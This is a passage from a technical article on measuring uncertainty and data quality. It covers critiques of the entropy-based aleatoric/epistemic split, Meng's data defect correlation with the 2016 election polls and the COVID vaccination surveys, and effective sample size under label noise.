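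- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are at their highest for the uniform distribution, which stands for complete ignorance.
- A3: Spreading the distribution out around the same mean raises epistemic and total uncertainty (or, in a weaker version, does not lower them).
- A4: Moving the distribution towards equal chances for every outcome raises aleatoric and total uncertainty, with a similar weaker version.
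- A5: Moving the distribution without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

An investigator who has seen no records and treats every disease rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible gives the next person a 50% chance of having the disease. The total entropy of that prediction is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (one bit). For a known rate θ, the entropy is −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ). Each of the two terms averages 1/4 over rates from 0 to 1, so the aleatoric part is 0.5 nats and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.193. Under the formula, 72% of her uncertainty counts as irreducible, even though she knows nothing about the disease.

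The table gives the same calculation in bits for other beliefs about the rate. The last column gives the variance of each label's probability, summed over the labels, which *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) proposes as an alternative.

| Plausible disease rates | Total entropy | Aleatoric entropy | Epistemic entropy | Epistemic variance, label-wise |
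|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.167 |
| Either 0% or 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Anything from 30% to 70% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| Anything from 60% to 100% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.068 | 0.027 |

Mutual information is highest for an investigator who has ruled out every rate except 0% and 100%. Wimmer and colleagues find this strange, because she knows much more than one who has ruled out nothing. A5 fails in the last two rows, where the ranges are equally wide but have different epistemic entropies. Wimmer and colleagues' own example compares 30–70% with 45–85%. They give 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second integral comes to about 0.043, so A5 fails only slightly in that example.

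Adding the two parts causes a further difficulty. With two outcomes, total entropy cannot exceed 0.693 nats, and neither part can be negative, so if the aleatoric part is 0.693, the epistemic part must be zero. This causes no problem within the formula itself, because the aleatoric part is an average entropy that reaches 0.693 only when every plausible rate is exactly 50%, which leaves nothing to learn about the rate.

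The conflict comes from the actual noise rather than the estimate of it. Suppose that half of a group really has the disease and the investigator hasn't seen any records. The actual noise is 0.693 nats, however many records she sees. Her ignorance is complete, so by A2 it should get the highest score, which is also 0.693. The sum would be 1.386, twice the maximum for total uncertainty, so if her ignorance gets its full score, the noise has to be scored as zero. Wimmer and colleagues prove this for any measures that share a scale and reach their maximum before learning starts. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the noise.

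They also trained two kinds of model to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and tested them on shapes closer and closer to squares. With an ensemble of networks, the growing uncertainty was mostly classed as noise, as Wimmer and colleagues had expected. With a Laplace approximation, which builds a second-order distribution around a single trained network, most of the uncertainty on the same inputs was classed as ignorance.

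### How far better measures help

The dispute over the investigator who has narrowed the rate to 0% or 100% is partly about what "epistemic" should mean. One accurate label would tell her the rate, so it would give her a full bit of information. A label would give the investigator who has ruled out nothing only 0.28 bits on average. These numbers are useful for choosing which case to label next. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the dispute as one between researchers who measure how much the plausible models disagree and researchers who measure how many plausible models remain. Others measure how far a case lies from the training data, and they can't answer the example until someone describes those data. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann argue in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* that ignorance and disagreement are both legitimate readings of epistemic uncertainty that fit different learning situations.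 They say disagreement appears when the data contain shortcuts, which are incidental features that happen to predict the label.

Two of the six properties, A2 and the strict form of A3, also conflict. Moving each rate in the uniform distribution to 100% with probability equal to the rate, and otherwise to 0%, keeps the mean the same and gives the belief that the rate is either 0% or 100%. This belief is a more spread-out version of the uniform one, so the strict form of A3 requires it to have higher epistemic uncertainty, while A2 allows nothing to be higher than the uniform. The weaker form of A3 is compatible with A2 only if the two beliefs tie. Failing A2 is therefore a weak objection to mutual information, because any measure that strictly increases with spread must fail it.

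Wimmer and colleagues report that mutual information also violates A3, but this appears to be a mistake. Mutual information is the average of a convex function minus the function's value at the mean, and spreading a distribution out around its mean cannot lower that difference. Sale and colleagues, who include four of the same five authors, later proved that a label-by-label version of the entropy measure satisfies A3.

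The label-wise variance repairs A5, giving 0.027 for both of the 40-point ranges in the table. It also satisfies A4 and reduces the share of the ignorant investigator's uncertainty that counts as aleatoric, but only from 72% to two-thirds. It is doubtful that the repair matters in practice. Sale and colleagues used the epistemic uncertainty of five-network ensembles to pick out images from an unfamiliar data set, and scored each measure by the chance that it ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one. With networks trained on photographs of objects and tested on house numbers, the variance scored 0.761 and mutual information 0.760. With networks trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the scores were 0.882 and 0.895.

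Sale and colleagues also justify adding the two parts, using proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the probabilities she believes. Total uncertainty is the smallest expected loss she can achieve knowing only the second-order distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss if she learned the true probability before forecasting, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy split, and squared error gives the variance split.

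Alamri and colleagues prove that A5 holds for every distribution only if the loss is quadratic. With two outcomes, quadratic loss limits the penalty for predicting events that practically never happen, whereas logarithmic loss does not. An analyst who worries about such predictions therefore has a reason to give up A5. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) makes this kind of trade. It divides the variance of each class's probability by twice that probability's mean so that rare classes count for more, and its measure fails A2 and A5. Mutual information thus fails A5 because of a choice of loss, which the analyst can change.

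Credal sets, which list the plausible probabilities without weighting them, handle complete ignorance better. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), epistemic uncertainty depends on how much the members of the set differ, regardless of where the set is located. Aleatoric uncertainty becomes a set of values instead of one number. An investigator without records would report that the noise could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, because she has no evidence for a narrower range.

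A credal set can also express doubt about the quality of records. If the investigator with B knows only that the process flipped between 0 and 20% of the labels, an observed rate of 38% is compatible with true rates from 30% to 38%. More records would not shrink that interval. The credal set therefore separates poor data from too little data, but only because she supplied the limits on the flip rate.

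These alternatives have not displaced the entropy split. *probly* (2026) still describes it as the standard practice for second-order distributions, while noting Wimmer and colleagues' criticism. Alamri and colleagues quote a 2026 defence by Sale and others, which attributes the distinction's alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". This fairly answers the complaint about formulas but doesn't address the one about features and models.

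### Two words for many quantities

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that no choice of formula would be enough, because researchers want to discuss more things than two words can cover. People use "aleatoric" for the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, and the average entropy that the model computes now. These differ in data set B, where the recorded labels are 38% yes (0.96 bits of entropy) and the true diagnoses are 30% yes (0.88 bits). "Epistemic" can likewise mean the drop in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the entropy of the model's parameters, or mutual information.

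Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. They argue that the conflict matters most for chatbots and other agents built on large language models, because these systems can ask questions. A user who wants to know when the first Harry Potter film came out may not have said in which country. The uncertainty is irreducible given only the user's words, but one follow-up question removes it. The defence that the features are fixed is harder to make here. Adding a column to a table changes the space of possible inputs, but a chatbot's input is always a string of text, and a longer conversation is just another string. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can still fix a moment in the conversation and define both terms at that moment, but the definition then leaves out the agent's choice of whether to ask another question.

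For such agents Kirchhof and colleagues propose studying three things other than the split: uncertainty due to underspecified requests, follow-up questions that reduce it, and answers that explain in words which possibilities remain and why. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous, and a test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, now several generations old, recognised ambiguous questions 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They accept that the split remains useful in training, especially for choosing which examples to label, and ask researchers who use the old terms to define them each time.

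### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a more general replacement based on decisions. Someone has to choose an action without knowing some fact, and a loss function specifies how bad each action would be in each possible case. Her uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any action has under her beliefs. If she has to state a number and the loss is squared error, the best action is to state the mean, and her uncertainty is the variance. If she has to state a probability distribution and the loss is logarithmic, her uncertainty is the entropy.

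Other decisions give other measures of uncertainty. Suppose a doctor considers a missed case of the disease five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. For a patient with a 30% chance of illness, treating has an expected loss of 0.7 and not treating 1.5, so her uncertainty, the expected loss of the better option, is 0.7. At 50% it falls to 0.5, because treatment is clearly right. Her uncertainty is greatest at about 17%, where the two options have the same expected loss, while entropy is greatest at 50%.

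Reducibility is then a prediction of how much particular data would reduce the uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reduction as the uncertainty now minus the uncertainty after new data arrive. Since the new data are unknown, they average this reduction over the data that a stated collection policy would produce. The reducible part is this average in the limit of infinite data, and the rest is irreducible.

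In the disease example, how far the uncertainty about a person can be reduced depends on the policy the investigator follows. After 300 cases in 1,000 clean records, the variance for the next person is 0.210. Collecting unlimited further clean records would reduce it by about 0.0002 on average. Testing the person for the blood marker would reduce it by 0.06 on average, if the rates for carriers and others are known. Adding unlimited records with B's faulty labels and treating them as accurate would move the prediction to 38% and raise the variance to about 0.236.

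The policy stops mattering if the model is Bayesian and includes the truth, the updating is exact, and the policy samples densely from the whole range of inputs. Any error in the model or the updating makes the policy matter again. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the reducible-irreducible split and instead estimating how much a finite batch of data would reduce uncertainty. To make that estimate, the model has to simulate the records the policy would collect, and these may not resemble the real ones.

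### Mutual information as a forecast

In this account, mutual information estimates how much unlimited data would reduce predictive entropy, by averaging the reduction over the parameter values that are currently plausible under the model. For the investigator without records, the estimate is 0.28 bits. Her predictive entropy will fall by 0.71 bits if the true rate turns out to be 5%, and won't fall at all if the rate is 50%. The estimate is a sensible average over what she considers possible, but it can be far from the actual reduction.

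Bickford Smith and colleagues measured the error with simple models trained on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The models could be updated exactly, and unlimited data were certain to reveal the truth, so any error came from simulating future data badly. Mutual information was a poor forecast of the long-run reduction when there were few observations, but the error shrank as the number of observations grew. Mutual information was a better forecast of how much one more observation would reveal about the parameters.

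This may explain an odd result in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which cases people should label. Choosing by mutual information worked better than choosing by total predictive entropy, even in settings where total entropy was the better forecast of the long-run reduction. A method that requests a few labels at a time benefits from a good short-run forecast. Bickford Smith and colleagues don't claim that this holds in every setting.

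Their simulations used accurate observations, so the forecast error eventually disappeared, but it may persist when labels are wrong. Alamri and colleagues split a model's expected loss into three terms. Two are the familiar disagreement between plausible models and the models' average uncertainty. The third, which they call grounding, is the distance between the average prediction and reality. In data set B, under squared error, grounding is the squared bias, 0.08² or 0.0064, which is more than 25 times the disagreement of about 0.0002 that the standard view would report as epistemic uncertainty.

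## The survey view: precision, selection and effective sample size

Survey statisticians have long studied the gap between an average and the truth, which Alamri and colleagues call grounding. They mostly estimate simple quantities, such as the share of adults who have been vaccinated, and need no second-order distribution. They compare data sets by effective sample size, both in Kish's sense, which counts only lost precision, and in a broader sense that also counts error from who was included in the records.

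### Precision lost to unequal weights

Suppose 60% of a group live in the countryside, but an investigator's 1,000 records cover 800 city people and only 200 country people. To restore the balance, she gives each country record a weight of 6 and each city record a weight of 1. The country records then carry 1,200 of the total weight of 2,000, which is 60%.

Her weighted average leans heavily on 200 people, so it varies more from sample to sample than a plain average of 1,000 records would. Kish's formula measures the loss. The weighted average is the sum of weight times value, divided by the sum of the weights. If the records are independent and their values all have the same variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the summed weights. A plain average of n random records has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal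 gives:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights sum to 2,000 and their squares sum to 800 × 1 + 200 × 36 = 8,000. Dividing the square of the sum, 4,000,000, by 8,000 gives an effective sample size of 500, half the actual sample. Statisticians often write the formula as n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In this case both are 2, so CV is 1 and the divisor is 2. Equal weights have a CV of zero, which gives the maximum effective sample size, n.

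If, as in data set C, ill people in both the city and the country were also half as likely as others to appear, the records would be about as informative as 14 clean random ones. Kish's formula would still give an effective sample size of 500.

### Records that resemble each other

Precision also falls when records come in clusters. Suppose an investigator picks 50 clinics at random and records 20 patients at each. Patients at one clinic tend to share a neighbourhood and a doctor, so their outcomes are more alike than those of patients at different clinics. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two patients at the same clinic, and m the number of patients per clinic.

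The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted in both orders. For n patients, the variances add up to nσ². Each patient shares a clinic with m − 1 others, and each of these pairings adds a covariance of rσ², for a total of n(m − 1)rσ². Dividing the combined variances and covariances by n² gives the variance of the average, (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r), so the effective sample size is n/(1 + (m − 1)r). With m = 20 and r = 0.05, the 1,000 patients have an effective sample size of 1,000/1.95, or about 513.

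Survey statisticians call the 1.95 a design effect. It is large despite the weak correlation because each patient shares a clinic with 19 others. Doubling the number of patients at each clinic would raise the effective size only from 513 to 678, while doubling the number of clinics would raise it to 1,026. With 50 clinics, the effective size cannot exceed 50/r = 50/0.05 = 1,000, however many patients each clinic has.

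### The same formula in simulation

Kish's formula also appears in importance sampling, a simulation method for computing an average under a probability distribution, the target, that is hard to draw from. The programmer draws from an easier distribution, the proposal, and weights each draw by the ratio of its target density to its proposal density. In 1992 Kong proposed a measure of how many draws from the target the weighted draws are equivalent to. In its usual form, each weight is divided by the total of the weights, and the measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the results. Multiplying top and bottom by the square of the total gives Kish's formula.

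Survey respondents correspond to the draws, and the population to the target. The programmer's job is easier because she can calculate each weight from the two densities, whereas a pollster has to estimate how likely each kind of person was to respond.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, guess that thousands of publications use Kong's measure. They filled in the missing steps of its derivation. It starts from an exact definition, the number of draws times the variance of an unweighted estimate from the target, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. Getting from there to the formula takes five assumptions or approximations:

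- The weighted estimate has a negligible bias. This is safe with many draws but not with few.
- The draws are independent and come from one proposal, although most of the algorithms that use the formula have several.
- A Taylor approximation is good enough for the variance of the weighted estimate, which is a ratio and has no simple exact variance.
- A second such approximation is good enough to remove the function being averaged from the formula. Kong and his co-authors admitted in 1994 that nothing guarantees this.
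- The target density integrates to 1. The derivation relies on this and later drops it.

The formula always gives a number between 1 and the number of draws. The exact effective sample size can be zero, when the weighted estimate has infinite variance, or larger than the number of draws, when the proposal concentrates on the region that matters most. The formula also gives the same answer for every function, although the same weighted draws may estimate one average well and another very badly. If a program copies a single draw a thousand times with equal weights, the formula gives 1,000.

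Some of these faults also occur in surveys. The usefulness of data set C depended on the question, but Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives an effective sample size of 1,000 for every question.

### An exact formula for the error of an average

An investigator can calculate both Kish's effective sample size and the one adjusted for clustering from her own records, because she chose the weights and can measure how similar patients at the same clinic are. The error from selection is harder to estimate because its formula is defined over the whole population.

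Let R be 1 for each person in the records and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be the value of interest, such as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The average of R over the population is f, the fraction recorded. The average of the recorded values is the population average of R × Y, divided by f. Subtracting the true average gives:

error = (average of R × Y − f × average of Y) / f

The bracket is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). The error is therefore:

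error = data defect correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of Y

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. Suppose C's 1,000 records come from a group of 100,000, so f is 1%. The data defect correlation is then −0.0271, the quantity factor is 9.95 and the standard deviation is 0.458. Their product is −0.124, which is C's error of 12.4 points.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to be in the records. It requires the recorded values to be correct, so it doesn't cover noisy labels.

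Squaring the formula gives the mean squared error. A random sample of size k has a mean squared error of about σ²/k, so setting the two equal and solving for k gives:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) ÷ (data defect correlation)²

For C this is 0.0101/0.000734, or 14, the same figure calculated earlier from its bias and variance. The number of records affects the effective size only through f, the fraction of the population they cover. In Meng's example, a data set that covers half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, with a correlation of 0.05 has an effective size of at most 400.

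Even a correlation of 0.05 is far larger than random sampling typically produces in a large population. The typical size under random sampling is 1/√N, where N is the population size, or about 0.003 for 100,000 people and 0.00008 for the 137 million Americans who voted in 2016. Meng shows that the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is exactly the correlation times √(N − 1). If the correlation stays fixed, this relative error grows with the population, which he calls the Law of Large Populations.

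Whether the correlation stays fixed is an empirical question. Suppose C grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, with ill people still half as likely as others to appear. The estimate would still be 17.6% and the effective size 14, but the correlation would go from −0.027 to −0.090 because f is larger. So the correlation depends on how much of the population the records cover as well as on who is willing to take part.

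The formula can also be used to decide whether to trust a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate or an administrative file that covers 80% of the population, a question that prompted Meng's work. The file gives the better estimate as long as its correlation is less than about 26 times the survey's. For a population the size of the American electorate, Meng supposed that non-response had raised the survey's correlation to five times its usual size under random sampling, or 0.00026. The file is then better if its correlation is below 0.0068. A file covering half the population would need a correlation below 0.0034, which real data can easily exceed.

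### The 2016 election

Calculating the correlation between R and Y requires knowing the actual error, and therefore the true value. The records alone aren't enough, because R equals 1 for everyone in them. Meng so used an election, where officials publish the true result afterwards. He took the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people, and kept the 35,829 whom public voter files confirmed as having voted. For each state, he compared the share who had said they would vote for a candidate with the candidate's actual share.

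The state correlations centred on zero for Hillary Clinton, but for Donald Trump they were almost all negative and centred near −0.005. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained Clinton's true result in 26 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, but contained Trump's only in the District of Columbia, Hawaii and Vermont, all places with few voters.

Meng also tested the Law of Large Populations by plotting each state's relative error against its number of voters on logarithmic scales. The slope should be 0.5 if the correlation is fixed and 0 if there is no selection bias. It was 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16). The Trump result is strong evidence of a systematic error that did not average out in larger states.

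Meng then applied the correlation to all the polls together, guessing very roughly that those in the last weeks of the campaign had reached up to 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. With f at 0.01 and a correlation of 0.005, he got an effective sample size of about 400 (0.0101/0.000025). A correlation of that size arises if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answer a poll. If half the voters back Trump, the pooled polls would then show him at 47.5%. Someone who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 points, when a realistic one is about 5 points.

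The figure of 400 comes from applying one survey's correlation to a much larger pool. If Trump's supporters had instead been as reluctant, relative to other voters, in the pool as they were in the survey, the correlation in the pool would have been larger in magnitude and the pool's effective size far below 400. The correlation may also reflect more than reluctance to respond. Meng coded each answer as Trump or not Trump, and the survey let people say they were undecided, so supporters who made up their minds late would produce a negative correlation even if they had answered as readily as anyone else.

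Small polls are less exposed to this kind of error because their intervals are wide. If the true share is 50% and the bias is 2 points, the usual interval of two standard errors either way contains the truth about 88% of the time with 400 respondents and about 2% of the time with 10,000. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

### The vaccination surveys

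Bradley and colleagues could check American vaccination surveys in a similar way, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of the doses given. In one week, 249,954 people answered the Facebook survey, which estimated that 46% of adults had received a first dose. The CDC's figure was 35.2%. The variance of a yes-or-no value with that rate is 0.352 × 0.648 = 0.228. Dividing it by the squared error, 0.108², gives an effective sample size of about 20. With roughly 250 million adults in the country, the data defect correlation was about 0.007.

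The same division gives an upper limit for each survey in May 2021, because the variance of a yes-or-no value is at most 0.25.

| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 (points) | Effective size, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 | 9 |
| Census Bureau | 75,000 a wave | 14 | 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 | 142 |

The last figure is the least reliable. Chance alone can shift an estimate from a sample of 1,000 by a couple of points, so a single error is a poor guide to the average squared error used in the definition. Chance has little effect on the estimates from the two large surveys.

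According to *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2023), the Facebook survey's team drew a random sample of adults every day from people who had used Facebook in the previous month, and placed an invitation at the top of their feeds. They first weighted the answers by age and gender to adjust for people who ignored the invitation. This weighting can't correct for a difference in response rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age and gender.

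Large errors were common outside the United States too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. The gap was statistically significant in 29 of them. The errors ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high, and the median absolute error was 9.8 points.

### The Facebook team's reply

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that their survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy. They object to judging the survey by its estimate of national vaccination, because their group at Carnegie Mellon University designed it in the spring of 2020 to detect local outbreaks quickly. Following each large county from day to day took tens of thousands of responses. A constant bias cancels out of estimates of change. For much of the pandemic,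 the share of respondents who knew someone sick in their community correlated strongly with officially reported cases.

Bradley and colleagues argued that the bias also spoiled comparisons between states. They ranked the states by vaccination rate on 27 March 2021 and found a Kendall correlation of 0.26 between the survey's ranking and the official one. The two rankings therefore put about 63% of pairs of states in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

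Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated 1,000 random samples at each of a range of sizes to see how well a random sample would have done. They found that matching the survey's correlation with the official ranking would take nearly 4,000 people. Even 20,000 would reach a correlation of only about 0.5, because the states' rates were still close together. Matching the survey would have taken more than 70,000 people in the early weeks and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. The survey's correlation had reached 0.8 by early May.

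So the same weekly responses had an effective sample size of about 20 for estimating the national rate and thousands for ranking the states. This supports Meng's point that data quality always depends on the particular study. But even an effective size of 4,000 is less than 2% of the 250,000 responses.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also dispute what a rising data defect correlation means. They imagine a population split into two halves. People in one half are four times as likely to answer the survey and twice as likely to be vaccinated as people in the other, and nobody's chance of answering changes over time. With these numbers, the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate. When 15% of the population are vaccinated, the estimate is 18%, and when 60% are, it is 72%. For a sample of 30,000 from 250 million people, that rise in vaccination roughly triples the correlation, from 0.0009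 to 0.0027, and cuts the effective sample size from about 140 to 17.

Bradley and colleagues had already said that the correlation could rise without any change in how people respond. Reinhart and Tibshirani's example shows how large this effect can be, so a rising correlation does not necessarily mean that the sampling method is getting worse. In their example, though, the estimate of the national rate would still have become less accurate each month.

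The example also weakens the claim that the survey was reliable for tracking trends. In the example, the true rate rises by 45 points and the survey's estimate by 54, so an analyst would get the direction and timing right but exaggerate the increase. Bradley and colleagues did find that the survey overstated how fast vaccination rose. Spotting a sudden local jump in symptoms is easier, because it requires only that the bias change slowly.

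The German surveys suggest that fixed response habits do not fully explain the errors. Seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 gave estimates that were too low, and most later ones gave estimates that were too high. In the two-group example the error can grow but never change sign, so either people's responses changed or the early and late surveys differed in design.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's strongest objection is that wrong answers can distort the data defect correlation. Bradley and colleagues calculated it by putting the survey's total error into Meng's formula, which assumes that every recorded value is correct. Suppose half of a population is vaccinated. If an intimidating interviewer visits a random sample and everyone claims to be vaccinated, the calculation gives a large correlation although the selection was random. If instead only vaccinated people respond, but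 half of them misread the question and answer it backwards, the estimate is 50%, which is correct. The calculation then gives a correlation of zero despite the extreme selection.

This affects the comparison between the three surveys, because they asked different questions. The Facebook and Census Bureau surveys asked people whether they had received a vaccine. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of several answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that unvaccinated people may have found it easier to be honest when they could say that a relative had been vaccinated. Some of the gap between 4.2 and 17 points may therefore come from the wording, but nobody had asked the same population both versions, so the size of this effect is unknown. Only the total error matters to someone who just needs the vaccination rate, but the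 calculated correlation doesn't help a survey designer decide whether to recruit differently or rewrite the question.

### Reducing the correlation by weighting

Online surveys reach many people cheaply, but they often produce a non-probability sample, in which the chance of selecting a particular set of people is unknown (*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*). *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* (Meng, 2022) treats the main methods for analysing such samples as different ways of shrinking the data defect correlation.

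With weights, his formula for the error becomes:

error = correlation of (R × weight) with Y × √((N − k)/k) × standard deviation of Y

Here k is Kish's effective sample size, so this exact formula connects the two meanings of the phrase. Weighting can only lower k, which makes the middle factor larger, so it helps only if it shrinks the correlation by a larger factor. In the city and country example, k falls from 1,000 to 500 and the middle factor grows by about 41%, so the weights help only if they bring the correlation below 71% of what it was. If weighting leaves the correlation unchanged, the change in Kish's count fully accounts for its effect on the error.

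Data set C shows both effects. Suppose its investigator learns from another source that ill people were half as likely to appear in the data, and gives each of them a weight of 2. The estimate returns to 30%. Kish's formula gives an effective size of 905, but the actual figure is about 690, because all the extra weight goes to the ill people, whose values are furthest from the average. That is still about fifty times the effective size of 14 without weighting.

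Investigators rarely know such a ratio. They usually know characteristics of the respondents, such as age and region, and have a second, random sample that records the same characteristics but not the outcome. They can then use either of two strategies, both of which rely on the fact that a constant is uncorrelated with any variable. They can estimate each person's chance of being in the records and weight by its inverse, so that the weighted R is on average the same for everyone. Or they can predict Y from the characteristics and work with the prediction errors, which average zero for every kind of person if the prediction model is right.

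Doubly robust methods do both and need only one of the two models to be right. Meng adds that both models can be wrong, provided their remaining errors are uncorrelated with each other across the population.

Both strategies assume that, among people with the same characteristics, those in the records have the same outcomes on average as those outside them. If ill people are less likely to appear than healthy people of the same age and region, neither works. Chooi recently found that a matched sample still had tiny effective sample sizes. Meng doubts that weighting can ever bring the correlation down to the level of a random sample in a large population, because the estimated weights contain errors.

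When investigators have only a rough idea of the bias, Meng suggests discarding some records. Suppose 60% of respondents say yes, and an earlier, similar survey suggests that people who would say yes are between 1.2 and 1.8 times as likely to respond as the rest. Randomly discarding 30% of the yes records lowers the estimate to about 51%. If the true ratio is 1.5, the correct figure is 50%, and the error shrinks from 10 points to about 1. If the ratio is 1.2, the correct figure is 55.6%, so the original estimate is about 4 points too high and the new one is about 4 points too low.

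The investigator loses 180 of 1,000 records this way, which is a small loss when bias dominates the error. Meng offers the idea as brainstorming and has so far worked it out only for yes-or-no questions. Like the other methods, it needs a fact from outside the sample, in this case the range of ratios from the earlier survey. After the 2016 election, he similarly suggested using that year's state correlations as a starting assumption about the 2020 polls.

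## The learning-theory view: poor data as a smaller amount of good data

Meng's formula for the error of an average holds only if every recorded value is correct. Learning theorists, who study how many records a method needs to reach a given accuracy, can also handle wrong values if they know what form the flaw takes. They look for the number of poor records that are as useful as one clean, randomly drawn record.

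### Labels flipped at a known rate

Suppose that a faulty process flips each label with probability h, as in data set B, and that the true disease rate is p. A record shows a yes if the person is ill and the label survives, or if the person is healthy and the label flips. The expected share of yes labels, q, is therefore:

q = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h = h + (1 − 2h)p

An investigator who knows h can run this backwards, as with data set B, by subtracting h from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2h. The observed share has variance q(1 − q)/n, and dividing the share by 1 − 2h divides its variance by (1 − 2h)². Clean random records would have a variance of p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives:

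effective sample size = n(1 − 2h)² × p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))

The factor (1 − 2h)² appears because flips narrow the range of observed rates. With h at 20%, true rates from 0 to 100% produce observed rates from only 20% to 80%. The other factor accounts for the extra scatter that flips cause by pushing the share of yes labels towards one half. The table gives the effective size of 1,000 labels.

| Flip rate | True rate 50% | True rate 30% | True rate 10% | True rate 1% |
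|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640 | 599 | 390 | 66 |
| 20% | 360 | 321 | 168 | 22 |
| 40% | 40 | 34 | 15 | 2 |

The discount is largest for rare conditions. At a true rate of 1% with 20% flips, about 206 of the 1,000 labels are yes, and only 8 of those belong to people who are ill. Labels carry no information at a flip rate of 50%, but they become informative again above it. Labels that are wrong 90% of the time are as useful as labels that are right 90% of the time, provided the analyst knows which kind she has.

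If an investigator ignores the flips, her estimate has a bias of h(1 − 2p) however many labels she collects, so her effective size can't exceed p(1 − p) divided by the squared bias. With data set B's rates, that limit is about 33. The last column of the next table shows the effect of correcting for a flip rate of 15% when the real rate is 20%.

| Labels | Effective size, flips corrected | Effective size, flips ignored | Effective size, corrected with the wrong rate |
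|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 321 | 32 | 162 |
| 100,000 | 32,088 | 33 | 256 |

With 100 labels, the wrong correction does slightly better than the right one, because dividing by 0.7 magnifies chance errors less than dividing by 0.6. With 100,000 labels, it does more than a hundred times worse. So roughly three noisy labels are worth one clean label at every sample size only if she knows the flip rate exactly.

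### Choosing a classifier from noisy labels

A classifier is a rule that predicts a label from a case's features. In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird worked out how many labelled cases a learner needs to choose a good rule from a finite list when some labels have been randomly flipped and one rule on the list is always right. Diochnos (2026) sets out the proof in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

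A rule with true error e disagrees with a recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. This happens with probability h + (1 − 2h)e. With 20% flips, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. The flips don't change the ranking of the rules, but they shrink the gap between these two from 10 points to 6. The learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, so he has to measure each rule's disagreement to within half the gap. Measuring a share to within t takes a number of records proportional to 1/t². If ε is the true error he will accept and δ the acceptable chance of failure, it is enough to have:

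n ≥ 2 ln(2 × number of rules/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2h)²)

For 1,000 rules, a 10% error and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 2,100 records without flips, 5,900 with 20% flips and 53,000 with 40% flips. The ratio of 5,900 to 2,100 is about 1/0.36, which matches the discount for estimating a rate of 50%.

The match is a little misleading, because the formula gives a sufficient number of records, not the smallest one. In this example, 94 records are enough when the labels are clean, because the learner can discard any rule that makes a single mistake. Diochnos notes that Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Roughly, this is because a perfect rule and one with true error ε give different answers only on a share ε of cases, so only those cases help to choose between them. In each of those cases the label matches the perfect rule with probability 1 − h, and it takes about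 1/(1 − 2h)² of them to see the difference. The total number of records needed is therefore about 1/(ε(1 − 2h)²), so the noise factor stays the same.

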